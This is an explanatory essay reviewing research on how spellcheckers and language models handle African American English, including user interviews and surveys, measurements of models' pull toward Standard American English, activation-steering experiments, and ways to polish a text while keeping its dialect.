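For *Should AI Mimic People?*, University of Washington researchers interviewed 13 Black Americans who already used writing tools, in video calls of about an hour. During the call, each participant also typed some gossip in Google Docs as if texting a best friend, then discussed the program's suggestions with the researchers. Black members of the team led the sessions, which may have made it easier for participants to speak frankly about race.

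Several participants, whom the paper identifies by number, found corrections hurtful. P2, a graduate student, said "I hate that red squiggly thing" about the line Word puts under her name and other Black people's names. It made her self-conscious about using the words it marked. P7, a systems administrator, said the tools made people like her feel that "we don't use proper English". P8, a portfolio manager, expected autocorrect to suggest "flake" for the slang word "fleek", because "it wasn't built for us".

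Most of these complaints are about names and slang. A developer could resolve many of them by adding words to a dictionary, but that would not help with habitual "be", since every spellchecker already accepts the word. These participants were hurt by seeing their community's usage marked as an error. A model that changes "be" to "is" and lists the change under "mistakes fixed" could easily have the same effect.

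The interviews may have drawn out stronger feelings than people have from day to day. Although the interviewers asked whether the tools helped with any challenges Black people face, they began by asking about the good and bad sides of being Black in America and later asked directly whether any features were "exclusionary to Black people". Still, P2 noticed hardly any corrections when she looked at her own gossip in Google Docs, and said "It doesn't affect my voice". P13, another graduate student, complained that Word changed what she meant to say, yet she used spellcheck constantly and was "all about it" for papers that had to follow a set style.

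The setting seems to explain much of this. P2 also resented corrections in private messages, where nobody had asked for standard English: "This is my own little chat bubble, like go away." She might welcome the same correction in an essay.

### Help with professional writing

Some of the people who resented corrections also used language models to polish their writing. P9, an undergraduate, said of AAE that "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong", and used ChatGPT to write polished emails and essays that would make a better impression. P5's word processor marked his middle name as a spelling mistake, and he used ChatGPT for emails and recommendation letters. P6 told ChatGPT whether he was writing to a friend or a professional and what language to use for each, an example of Bell's audience design.

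P1, who had asked of the corrections, "it's incorrect to who?", still thought a text generator could help people write emails and job applications that would get through automated screening and get their foot "through the door, which is always the hardest part". Her reasoning is similar to Delpit's about gatekeepers. The researchers write that "a substantial number" of participants saw such benefits, but they don't give a count.

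P8 was bluntest about the appeal of these tools. She said that people who want to sound more intelligent go to Grammarly and end up sounding American, "or like a Caucasian person". She then explained that "American" and "white" did not mean the same thing to her, although they did to some people. She was describing who readers associate with the tool's English, not saying that white people write better. She used Grammarly herself, so people can evidently recognise whose English a tool produces and still find it useful.

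Whether people asked for help only partly explains why they dislike corrections and like polish. The researchers suggest that participants turned to the tools partly because years of corrections had made them doubt their writing. If so, the tools create some of their own demand. Thirteen interviews can't show how often that happens, and people had plenty of reasons to worry about their English before spellcheckers existed. Still, asking for help doesn't necessarily mean someone is content with the standard.

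A larger survey also found demand for standard English in professional settings. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans about seven uses of a language model. These included assistants for work and for personal tasks, a customer service bot, an avatar that teaches a course, and software that completes sentences in emails and text messages. For each, participants chose one of five answers:

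- The model should always use SAE.
- It should always use AAE.
- It should detect which of the two the user is using and match it.
- It should have a setting that lets the user switch between them.
- They had no preference as long as the system worked.

Most participants chose either SAE or the switch. They leaned towards SAE in formal settings and for completing tasks, and were more open to AAE in personal and casual settings. They preferred SAE for email, and were more willing to let the model detect their dialect in text messages than in other uses.

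The email question is the closest to the agency employee's situation, because the software adds words to a message that the user will send under their own name. But completing a sentence differs from rewriting a draft. Someone who already writes work emails in SAE will want the next few words in SAE too, so their answer doesn't show what they would want a model to do with a draft in AAE.

Automatic detection could also go wrong in a rewrite. It suits text messages, since a person who starts a text in AAE probably wants to finish it that way. But the employee may have pasted in a draft in AAE to get a version in SAE, and a model that matched the draft's dialect would not provide one. A switch avoids this problem because the user chooses the dialect.

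The labels on such a switch would matter. P13 suggested that Word could have a "writer's mode" and an "academic mode", then took the idea back because tying "academic" to standard English would be "still exclusionary". Calling the two settings "professional" and "AAE" would have the same problem. A developer could instead offer "change to Standard American English" and "keep my grammar" as two options under "professional".

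### Reactions to imitation

In the last part of each session for *Should AI Mimic People?*, the interviewer pasted the participant's gossip into ChatGPT and asked it to add ten sentences in the same tone and vernacular. P4, a computer science student, gave the result an "A for effort" but said she wouldn't talk like that. P1 thought hers read like a script. ChatGPT had turned her story about spilled coffee into a lesson about being responsible for one's actions. P13 said the slang reminded her of 1970s films with Black characters, and that it was "almost disrespectful" for ChatGPT to continue what she was saying.

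Not everyone wanted the tools to avoid AAE. P6 had the opposite complaint about ChatGPT, which had written him dialogue that began "Hey, dude". P5 and P12 thought tools that could communicate in AAE would be more inclusive. Even P13 thought a model might sometimes reply in AAE, if it avoided stereotypes.

None of these participants was reacting to a rewrite. ChatGPT had to invent AAE to continue the gossip and present it as the participant's own words, whereas a model can keep "be" in the employee's email just by leaving the employee's word alone. P13's dislike of having ChatGPT "regurgitate" her community's language is a good reason for a rewrite not to add dialect features, but not a reason to remove those already there.

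*Finding A Voice* measured reactions to chatbots that reply in AAE. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 translated the chatbot's lines in 100 ready-made conversations into AAE at three strengths. In each conversation, the chatbot played a role such as doctor, teacher or companion. Twelve students who had grown up around AAE and used it often rated the results. The SAE version had the best average rating on every measure, with especially large leads on trustworthiness and on whether the chatbot's manner suited its role. Ratings generally fell as the amount of AAE rose.

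Ratings of spoken chatbots differed from ratings of written text. Eight students, some of whom had also rated the text, heard conversations with either a standard American voice or a synthetic African American one. They gave the highest ratings to the chatbot that spoke SAE in the African American voice. When the wording included a little AAE, that voice still scored higher than the standard chatbot on warmth and on how similar listeners found it to themselves. These students apparently liked a chatbot that sounded like someone from their community, so we can't attribute their low ratings of written AAE to a general preference for white speech.

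A voice can also convey an accent without odd spelling. In the written versions, the models respelled words to suggest an accent, making more than three such changes per turn in the strongest versions. The researchers think these respellings probably explain why the strongest versions were rated poorly, including for offensiveness. The milder versions were about as inoffensive as SAE, though students still preferred SAE.

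Sandoval and colleagues found a more favourable reaction to imitation. They had 228 Black American annotators make 8,654 judgements on 1,357 texts. Each text began with a real person's words, from an interview or a tweet, and continued with either that person's own words or a model's. Without knowing whose continuation they were reading, annotators rated their agreement with six statements, such as that it sounded like someone making fun of Black speech, or that it would offend them if a chatbot said it. The table gives the average ratings for the AAE texts, from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

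| Who wrote the continuation | Interviews: mocking | Interviews: offensive | Tweets: mocking | Tweets: offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original person | −0.88 | −0.78 | −0.79 | −0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.57 | −0.86 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 | −0.46 | −0.53 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Mixtral | −0.74 | −0.86 | −0.20 | −0.55 |

On average, annotators did not find the imitations mocking or offensive, but were roughly neutral about Llama's tweets. They rated only Llama's tweets significantly worse than the human originals on these two statements. They also judged the models' AAE about as authentic as the transcribed speech, or more authentic.

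The averages can hide strong objections. One annotator agreed as strongly as possible that a passage by GPT-4o mini would be offensive coming from a chatbot. The passage praised a school and contained ordinary AAE such as "they be lookin' out for the kids". The totals come to about six judgements per text, one for each statement, so most texts must have had only one rater. We therefore can't tell whether other people would have reacted the same way.

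These results don't really conflict with the chatbot ratings, because a person can find a sentence inoffensive and still prefer a different one. In addition, the models in the annotation study imitated someone chatting to an interviewer, while many of the chatbots played professionals. People may accept AAE from an interviewee but find it odd from a virtual doctor.

### Why people might prefer Standard American English

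Sandoval and colleagues attribute the preference for SAE in formal settings to ideas about professionalism and a wish for consistency and efficiency, but the five answers can't confirm this interpretation. People may also choose SAE because they expect readers to penalise AAE, so accepting an SAE edit doesn't prove that they like it. P8 said that people who don't write in the expected way risk having others "look down on you".

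The expectation of being penalized for using AAE explains the answers to the email question well, but the chatbot ratings less well. The students in *Finding A Voice* were reading somebody else's conversation, so no manager would think less of them for what the chatbot wrote. They could still have learned from such penalties to see AAE as out of place in a doctor's message. The researchers suggest a milder explanation, that people are used to technology that uses SAE and might change their minds with more exposure to other varieties.

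Poor imitation probably contributed too. The researchers had asked for the speech of a middle-aged Black woman, but raters commented that most of the models sounded more like a young man. The chatbots also seem to have used AAE more heavily than most people do even when relaxed. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) draws on real conversations between AAE speakers and Black interviewers they knew well. In 500 turns of talk, a linguist counted 106 instances of five grammatical features, including habitual "be" and negative concord, or about one for every five turns. Claude's medium and strong versions averaged nearly two grammatical features per turn. Claude's figure covers more kinds of feature, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large.

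But density can't be the whole explanation, because even the mildest versions were rated lower than SAE. Raters thought those versions were grammatical and kept the original meaning, but trusted them less. Nobody tested chatbot lines written by an AAE speaker, so it is uncertain how much of the remaining gap comes from the dialect and how much from the way models write it.

Knowing what people prefer can settle some practical questions, even without knowing why they prefer it. If an AAE speaker asks for SAE, a model should supply it without a lecture about identity. Nothing in these studies suggests that people want a tool to resist that request. People also want some control over the choice, which supports offering an AAE version to those who would use it. The studies don't settle what "make this sound professional" means when the user hasn't mentioned dialect, because none of them asked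 people which rewrite they wanted for an AAE draft of their own.

An experiment that did so could also separate the explanations. AAE speakers would bring a draft of a work email. Skilled editors who speak AAE would write two formal versions, one in SAE and one in AAE, and a model would write a third, also in AAE. Participants would then choose a version for a recruiter they had never met and a version for a manager who uses AAE at work. Those who chose SAE only for the recruiter would probably be guarding against a penalty. If participants accepted the editors' AAE but not the model's, the problem would be the model's imitation of the dialect. If some chose SAE for both readers even though good AAE was available, it would be fair to conclude that SAE is simply their professional English.

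### Whose preferences the studies measured

The 13 interviewees came largely from one researcher's circle. He advertised on his own Instagram and LinkedIn accounts, in large group chats he belonged to and on university Slack channels. Of the 172 people who answered, 71 qualified and 13 finished the study. Twelve of the 13 were under 35, and many were students, several of them in computing. Interviews like these are good for learning how people react and why, but they can't show how common each reaction is.

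The survey is better for that, though still imprecise. Even a random sample of 104 people would give a result of 50% a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. Sandoval and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so everyone in the survey was comfortable doing tasks online. About half had grown up in the South, and 81 had attended at least some college. Participants had to be familiar with AAE but did not have to speak it, so some of those who wanted SAE in email may have spoken only SAE.

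People with less education are therefore scarce in all three studies. This matters because Green associates AAE particularly with the working class. The students who rated the chatbots used AAE constantly, but they had got into a university, which generally requires a good command of SAE. A warehouse worker who finds SAE difficult might value a rewrite much more than these students do, or might be more reluctant to send a message that sounds like somebody else.

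Black Americans also disagree about whose English SAE is. P8 thought Grammarly's output would sound white to many people. In the annotation study, people agreed on average that SAE passages from radio interviews were likely to come from a white American (0.83 on the same scale) and, less strongly, from a Black American (0.15). Developers therefore can't use a survey of Black Americans to set a rule for Black users, some of whom already write in SAE. The survey is more useful for deciding which options to offer everyone.

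Some of these findings will go out of date sooner than others. The interviews had ended by January 2024, and the other two studies used models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now well behind the best. Complaints about ChatGPT's dated slang may not apply to newer versions. The reasons for wanting SAE in a job application depend on employers, who have probably changed much less.

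## Whether models can polish a text and keep its dialect

If the agency employee wanted a formal message in AAE, a model would have to write something like "The client intake system be unavailable on Fridays, and didn't nobody notify the clients", without drifting into SAE or adding slang. Researchers have tested most of the abilities this requires, but in other tasks, such as answering messages and continuing tweets.

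### What models write when nobody mentions dialect

Early results were poor. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 reply to about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. Two reviewers then looked for ten distinctive features of each variety. They counted 63 instances in the AAE messages and 2 in the replies, a loss of almost 97%. For the other seven less prestigious varieties, including Indian and Scottish English, the losses ranged from 84% to 98%. Replies to SAE messages kept 78% of the SAE features.

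The dialect features that GPT-3.5 kept in its replies were mostly vocabulary, such as "nyama choma", the name of a dish, which it repeated from a message in Kenyan English. It kept hardly any of the grammar that sets these varieties apart. A reply in SAE isn't necessarily a fault, since people don't expect everyone who writes back to share their dialect, but a rewrite of the employee's message would have to keep its grammar.

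GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models do somewhat better in a comparable test. De Timmerman and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers and asked them to write the next turn, without mentioning dialect. Each model wrote 50 versions per excerpt. A classifier found at least one of five features of AAE grammar in 7.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's turns and 7.1% of Gemini's, compared with 14% of the turns people actually spoke. When Gemini reasoned through intermediate steps before writing, the share fell to 5.0%.

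These models used AAE grammar roughly a third to a half as often as the speakers did. The speakers' rate is imprecise because it comes from only 100 turns. The researchers also gave the models a one-line SAE summary of what each turn should say, which may have pulled them towards SAE. The models can evidently produce some AAE, but in most conversations they don't. Gemini with reasoning used none in 63 of the 100 excerpts, yet for a handful of excerpts AAE appeared in nearly all 50 attempts.

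Models can also make a text more formal when nobody asks them to, as they did with van Nuenen's stories, but this depends on the kind of text. German often forces a choice between formal and informal wording, as with its two words for "you". *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a study of machine translation, found that models without instructions chose the formal option for 78.0% of call-centre sentences but only 10.6% of casual chat. A note about a broken intake system is probably more like the call-centre sentences. The employee asked for formality, so the default does no harm by itself, but it becomes a problem if the only formal English a model has learned is SAE.

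### Measuring the preference for SAE

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* measures the pull towards SAE more directly. The researchers took 17,495 tweets from accounts that an earlier project had identified as probably belonging to African Americans. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into SAE, then translated the result back into AAE. Dropping 16 failures left 17,479 triplets of an original tweet, an SAE version and a second AAE version, which the researchers call REAL-AAE.

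The second AAE version is a check on the translation. If it differs in meaning from the original, the SAE version has probably lost some of the meaning. Three native speakers of AAE also read 2,000 of the triplets. In 91.3% of cases, all three gave the same answer about whether the SAE version kept the meaning, which measures their agreement with one another rather than how often the translation was right.

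The researchers then split each tweet and its SAE version at matching points into an opening and a continuation. They tested six models that anyone can download: Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.1, Phi-3, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. After the AAE opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". To measure such preferences, the researchers calculated how strongly a model favours the continuation that matches the opening, where P(a | b) is the probability of a after b:

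- After an SAE opening: b(SAE) = log P(SAE continuation | SAE opening) − log P(AAE continuation | SAE opening)
- After an AAE opening: b(AAE) = log P(AAE continuation | AAE opening) − log P(SAE continuation | AAE opening)

The overall score is the average of b(SAE) − b(AAE). It is zero if a model matches both dialects equally strongly and positive if it leans towards SAE. All six scores were positive, from 35 for Llama 3.1 to 89 for Gemma 3.

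The researchers also showed the models both continuations and asked which was better. After AAE openings, Phi-4 chose the SAE continuation 59.9% of the time, and Phi-3, Mistral and Llama also chose SAE more often than not. DeepSeek split its choices evenly. Gemma chose AAE 63.4% of the time, the most of any model, although it leaned furthest towards SAE on the probability score. The multiple-choice results depend on where the researchers cut the tweets. When they cut at the midpoint, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation 60.1% of the time instead of 40.1%. The researchers attribute the change to missing or repeated words where mismatched halves meet, and rely mainly on the probability score.

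That score has its own weakness, because the AAE continuations often have unusual spelling as well as AAE grammar. One reads "when Im On Hold For less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp", and its SAE version standardizes everything. A model could assign the SAE version a higher probability because of the spelling alone. A model also wrote the SAE versions, and machine-written text tends to be easy for models to predict. Van Nuenen found that GPT-2 predicted rewrites by three newer models better than the human originals. Some of the preference for SAE is probably a preference for standard spelling and machine-written prose.

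The models did respond somewhat to the writer's dialect. Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation about twice as often after an AAE opening (40.1%) as after an SAE one (20.9%), but still less than half the time.

The researchers also sorted the tweets by grammar. In every model, the preference for SAE was strongest for tweets with clause-level constructions, especially negative concord. It was weaker for the group of features that includes habitual "be". This suggests that "ain't nobody told the clients" is more likely to be lost in a rewrite than "be down", although the test can't confirm it. In the example about the dishes, the negatives are in the opening, which the model can't change. The formula also doesn't adjust for length, so the effect of a feature that occurs mostly in long tweets could seem stronger than it is.

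### Steering a model towards AAE

The same researchers reduced the preference by changing the models' internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which engineers call a hidden state. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to some hidden states while the model runs. It shifts what the model writes without any further training. The researchers did this in three steps:

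1. They found a direction. They ran 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE openings through the model and recorded the hidden state at the last token. In each layer they subtracted the SAE hidden state from the AAE one, averaged the differences over all pairs and scaled the result to a length of 1. The result, v(l), points from SAE towards AAE in layer l.
2. They chose the layers by causal tracing. They added random noise to the model's input wherever a tweet had an AAE feature, then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time and measured how far each restoration moved the model back towards the AAE continuation. They kept the four layers with the largest effect and gave each a weight, w(l), in proportion to its effect. The four weights add up to 1.
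3. They added the weighted direction to every hidden state h in those four layers:

h′ = h + β × w(l) × v(l)

The number β sets the strength, and a value of zero leaves the model unchanged. If β is 0.6 and a layer's weight is 0.5, the layer receives 0.3 times its direction at every token. The researchers chose β for each model on 1,000 pairs and tested the result on 2,000 others.

The table shows how often each model chose the AAE continuation after an AAE opening. "Examples" means that the prompt included four worked examples of matching the dialect. "Fine-tuning" means LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. The last column shows the change in perplexity on SAE, where a rise means that the model has become worse at predicting SAE text.

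| Model | Unchanged | Examples | Fine-tuning | Steering | Rise in SAE perplexity with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% | 4.5% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 56.9% | 19.4% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 66.2% | 0.7% |
| Gemma | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama | 41.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% | 1.3% |

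Steering gained 18 to 24 percentage points, about twice as much as the best alternative, and did very little harm to SAE performance in five of the six models. The harm was greater in Phi-3, and would have been in Phi-4 at full steering strength, which raised its SAE perplexity from about 27 to 45. Scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed. The percentages are more reliable for comparing methods than as absolute rates. For example, Gemma matched AAE openings 63.4% of the time in the earlier test but only 42.9% here before any steering. The researchers point out that the tests used different tweets, but the gap is large for two samples from one collection.

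Three native speakers on the research team also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE openings without knowing which was which. They thought the steered one matched the dialect better in 73% of comparisons and the unsteered one in 10%. They marked 35% of the unsteered continuations as exaggerated or stereotyped, but only 5% of the steered ones. Apparently, the unsteered models often produced poor AAE as well as switching to SAE.

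The main difficulty for a professional rewrite is that the direction captures every average difference between the tweets and their translations, probably including casual spelling and a chatty tone as well as habitual "be". Adding it to a model that is writing to a manager could preserve "didn't nobody" but also bring back "Imma". To separate dialect from informality, researchers would need pairs of equally formal texts in the two dialects, and there is little formal written AAE to draw on. Steering also requires access to the model's hidden states, which a developer has but someone typing into a chatbot doesn't.

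### How well models understand and write AAE

Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) tested how well models translate between AAE and mainstream English in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*. They collected AAE texts from tweets, Reddit, song lyrics, interviews and focus groups, and native speakers rewrote them in mainstream English, which gave 346 usable pairs. Four models, including GPT-4, then translated each text into the other variety. Judges generally found the models' mainstream English more human-like and closer to the intended variety than the models' AAE.

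However, the models were worse at preserving meaning when they translated out of AAE. An SAE rewrite can therefore be more fluent but less faithful, as "The intake system is down" would be. The models also made mistakes when translating into AAE. For example, ChatGPT changed "the only thing working" to "the only thing keepin' me going".

Some models have since become good at recognising AAE. De Timmerman and colleagues asked models whether each of their 100 excerpts contained habitual "be", negative concord or any of three other features, and compared the answers with a linguist's. Gemini with reasoning scored an F1 of 0.91 with its best instructions. Without reasoning, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini scored between 0.62 and 0.69. With human-edited instructions, all of them found every excerpt containing habitual "be" or negative concord, the two features in the employee's message, though each feature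 appeared in fewer than 15 excerpts. Most of their mistakes were false alarms.

The researchers asked whether habitual "be" was present, not what it meant, so a model could pass the test without understanding the form and still turn "be down" into "is down". Recognising the dialect also doesn't lead a model to use it. Gemini with reasoning was the best at finding AAE and used it least in its own turns.

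Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 write interviews and tweets in AAE from scratch, and compared these with real ones. In the interviews, Gemma used "ain't" three times as often as real speakers did (254 sentences in every 10,000, against 85), but negative concord only about a third as often (188 against 515). Llama showed a milder version of the same pattern, while GPT-4o mini hardly used either feature. A writer who knew AAE mainly by reputation might make the same mistake as Gemma, using a well-known word without the grammar that usually accompanies it.

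This may not show inability. The interview prompt told the model to be an African American from a particular city but did not ask for AAE, which not all African Americans speak. The tweet prompt did ask for AAE, and Gemma used habitual "be" at close to the human rate (36 times in 10,000 sentences, against 44). These counts are also uncertain. The program that found habitual "be" was 99% accurate on a sample, but a 1% error rate would mean 100 errors in 10,000 sentences, more than either count.

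Dunlap and McCoy also read some of the interviews and found stereotyped life stories about absent fathers, gangs and basketball as an escape. These stereotypes matter less for a rewrite, because the employee has already supplied the content.

### The task nobody has tested

In these studies, models replied to messages, continued texts, translated between dialects or wrote AAE from scratch. No researcher asked a model to make an AAE text more formal while keeping its dialect. The results apply only loosely to that task, because it is easier in one respect and harder in another than the tasks they studied.

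Polishing a message in AAE is easier than continuing a tweet in one respect, because the dialect is already on the page. A model continuing a tweet has to produce new AAE, but one polishing the employee's message can copy "be" and concentrate on "down" and "told". Polishing is harder in another respect, because the request for formality pushes the model towards SAE. A model trained on AAE mostly from tweets and lyrics may have no pattern for a formal sentence containing "didn't nobody". It is not known which effect is stronger, and REAL-AAE warns that its results may not hold for formal writing. The models in the dialect studies are also well behind the best now available, so current systems may do better than any of these figures suggest.

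A first test would not be hard to run. The REAL-AAE raters judged which text better kept the writer's dialect, which read more naturally, and whether either sounded exaggerated. AAE speakers could answer the same questions about rewritten work messages, and also judge whether each rewrite is more formal than the original and keeps its meaning. A model that scored well on dialect only because it barely changed the message would fail on formality.

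### Explicit instructions

The easiest measure is to tell the model to keep the dialect. The finding that steering beats prompting is little evidence of whether this works, because the plain instruction the researchers tried was to treat AAE and SAE as equivalent and judge only by meaning. A model that followed this instruction would have no reason to choose the AAE continuation.

A variation of the experiment in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* comes closer to testing this. When the researchers asked for the most "stylistically consistent" continuation instead of the best one, Phi-3, Mistral and Llama chose SAE less often after AAE openings, by 1 to 7 percentage points. Phi-4 and Gemma chose it more often, by about 3 and 6 points. Asking for consistent style in general terms apparently has little effect.

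Asking a model to imitate the writer can do harm. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the style and tone of the messages it was answering, native speakers of the less prestigious varieties found that its replies showed less understanding and more stereotyping. GPT-4 understood the messages better and sounded warmer, but its stereotyping was 18% worse. "Keep my grammar" is a safer request than "write like me" because it doesn't require the model to invent anything.

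The best evidence on rewriting comes from van Nuenen, though the stories in that study were not chosen for dialect. Asking models to preserve the author's voice helped, but the choice of model made a bigger difference. Without that request, GPT-5.4 changed the stories less (an average effect of 0.60) than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did when asked to preserve the voice (0.93 and 0.97). Van Nuenen also cites research in which models changed the meaning and made the text more formal and impersonal even when asked for "minimal edits" or grammar corrections.

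Specific instructions probably work better than hints. One test in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* used translations where only the previous sentence revealed a person's gender. Models got the gender right 47.0% of the time without that sentence, 67.5% with it and 72.9% when an instruction stated the gender. Translating gender is a very different task from preserving habitual "be", but the result gives the employee some reason to write "keep 'be' and 'didn't nobody'" rather than rely on the model to infer this from the draft.

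De Timmerman and colleagues object to relying on such requests, because the people these systems already serve badly then have to ask for equal treatment. The objection is a strong one here, since a colleague who writes in SAE never has to add "keep my grammar". But a developer could put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing directions that a chatbot receives before the user types anything. Van Nuenen found much the same pattern of changes whether a request came from the user or in the system prompt, so the instruction may work about as well there.

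An instruction that names particular forms also lets a program check the result. If "didn't nobody" is missing from the rewrite, the program can send the text back before the user sees it. This check would be less reliable for "be", because "will be unavailable" contains the same word with a different meaning.

### Visible edits and two versions

None of these studies tested whether showing people the edits helps them keep their dialect. Ordinary software can easily compare the draft with the rewrite and mark every changed word. The participants who didn't notice how far edited drafts were from their own style had no earlier version to compare them with, so marked changes might well have helped them.

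Explaining the edits is harder, since the model has to identify which words are dialect. When De Timmerman and colleagues gave Gemini instructions that people had edited, about a quarter of the features it reported were not there, even with reasoning. This fell to about 15% when Gemini used instructions it had written itself, after the researchers told it to avoid false alarms. Without reasoning, the models were wrong roughly half the time under the edited instructions. A note based on such reports would sometimes label an ordinary SAE phrase as dialect, which could irritate users as much as a false correction. It would be safer to mark all the changes and comment only on the forms that models recognise reliably.

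Offering two versions is also untested, and the comparison may not be fair. If models still write SAE better than AAE, as Deas and colleagues found, the employee might choose the SAE version only because it is better written. The AAE version should therefore stay close to the employee's own sentence, so that the model adds as little as possible. The model also shouldn't recommend either version, because models' ratings of AAE mostly got worse when it appeared next to SAE.
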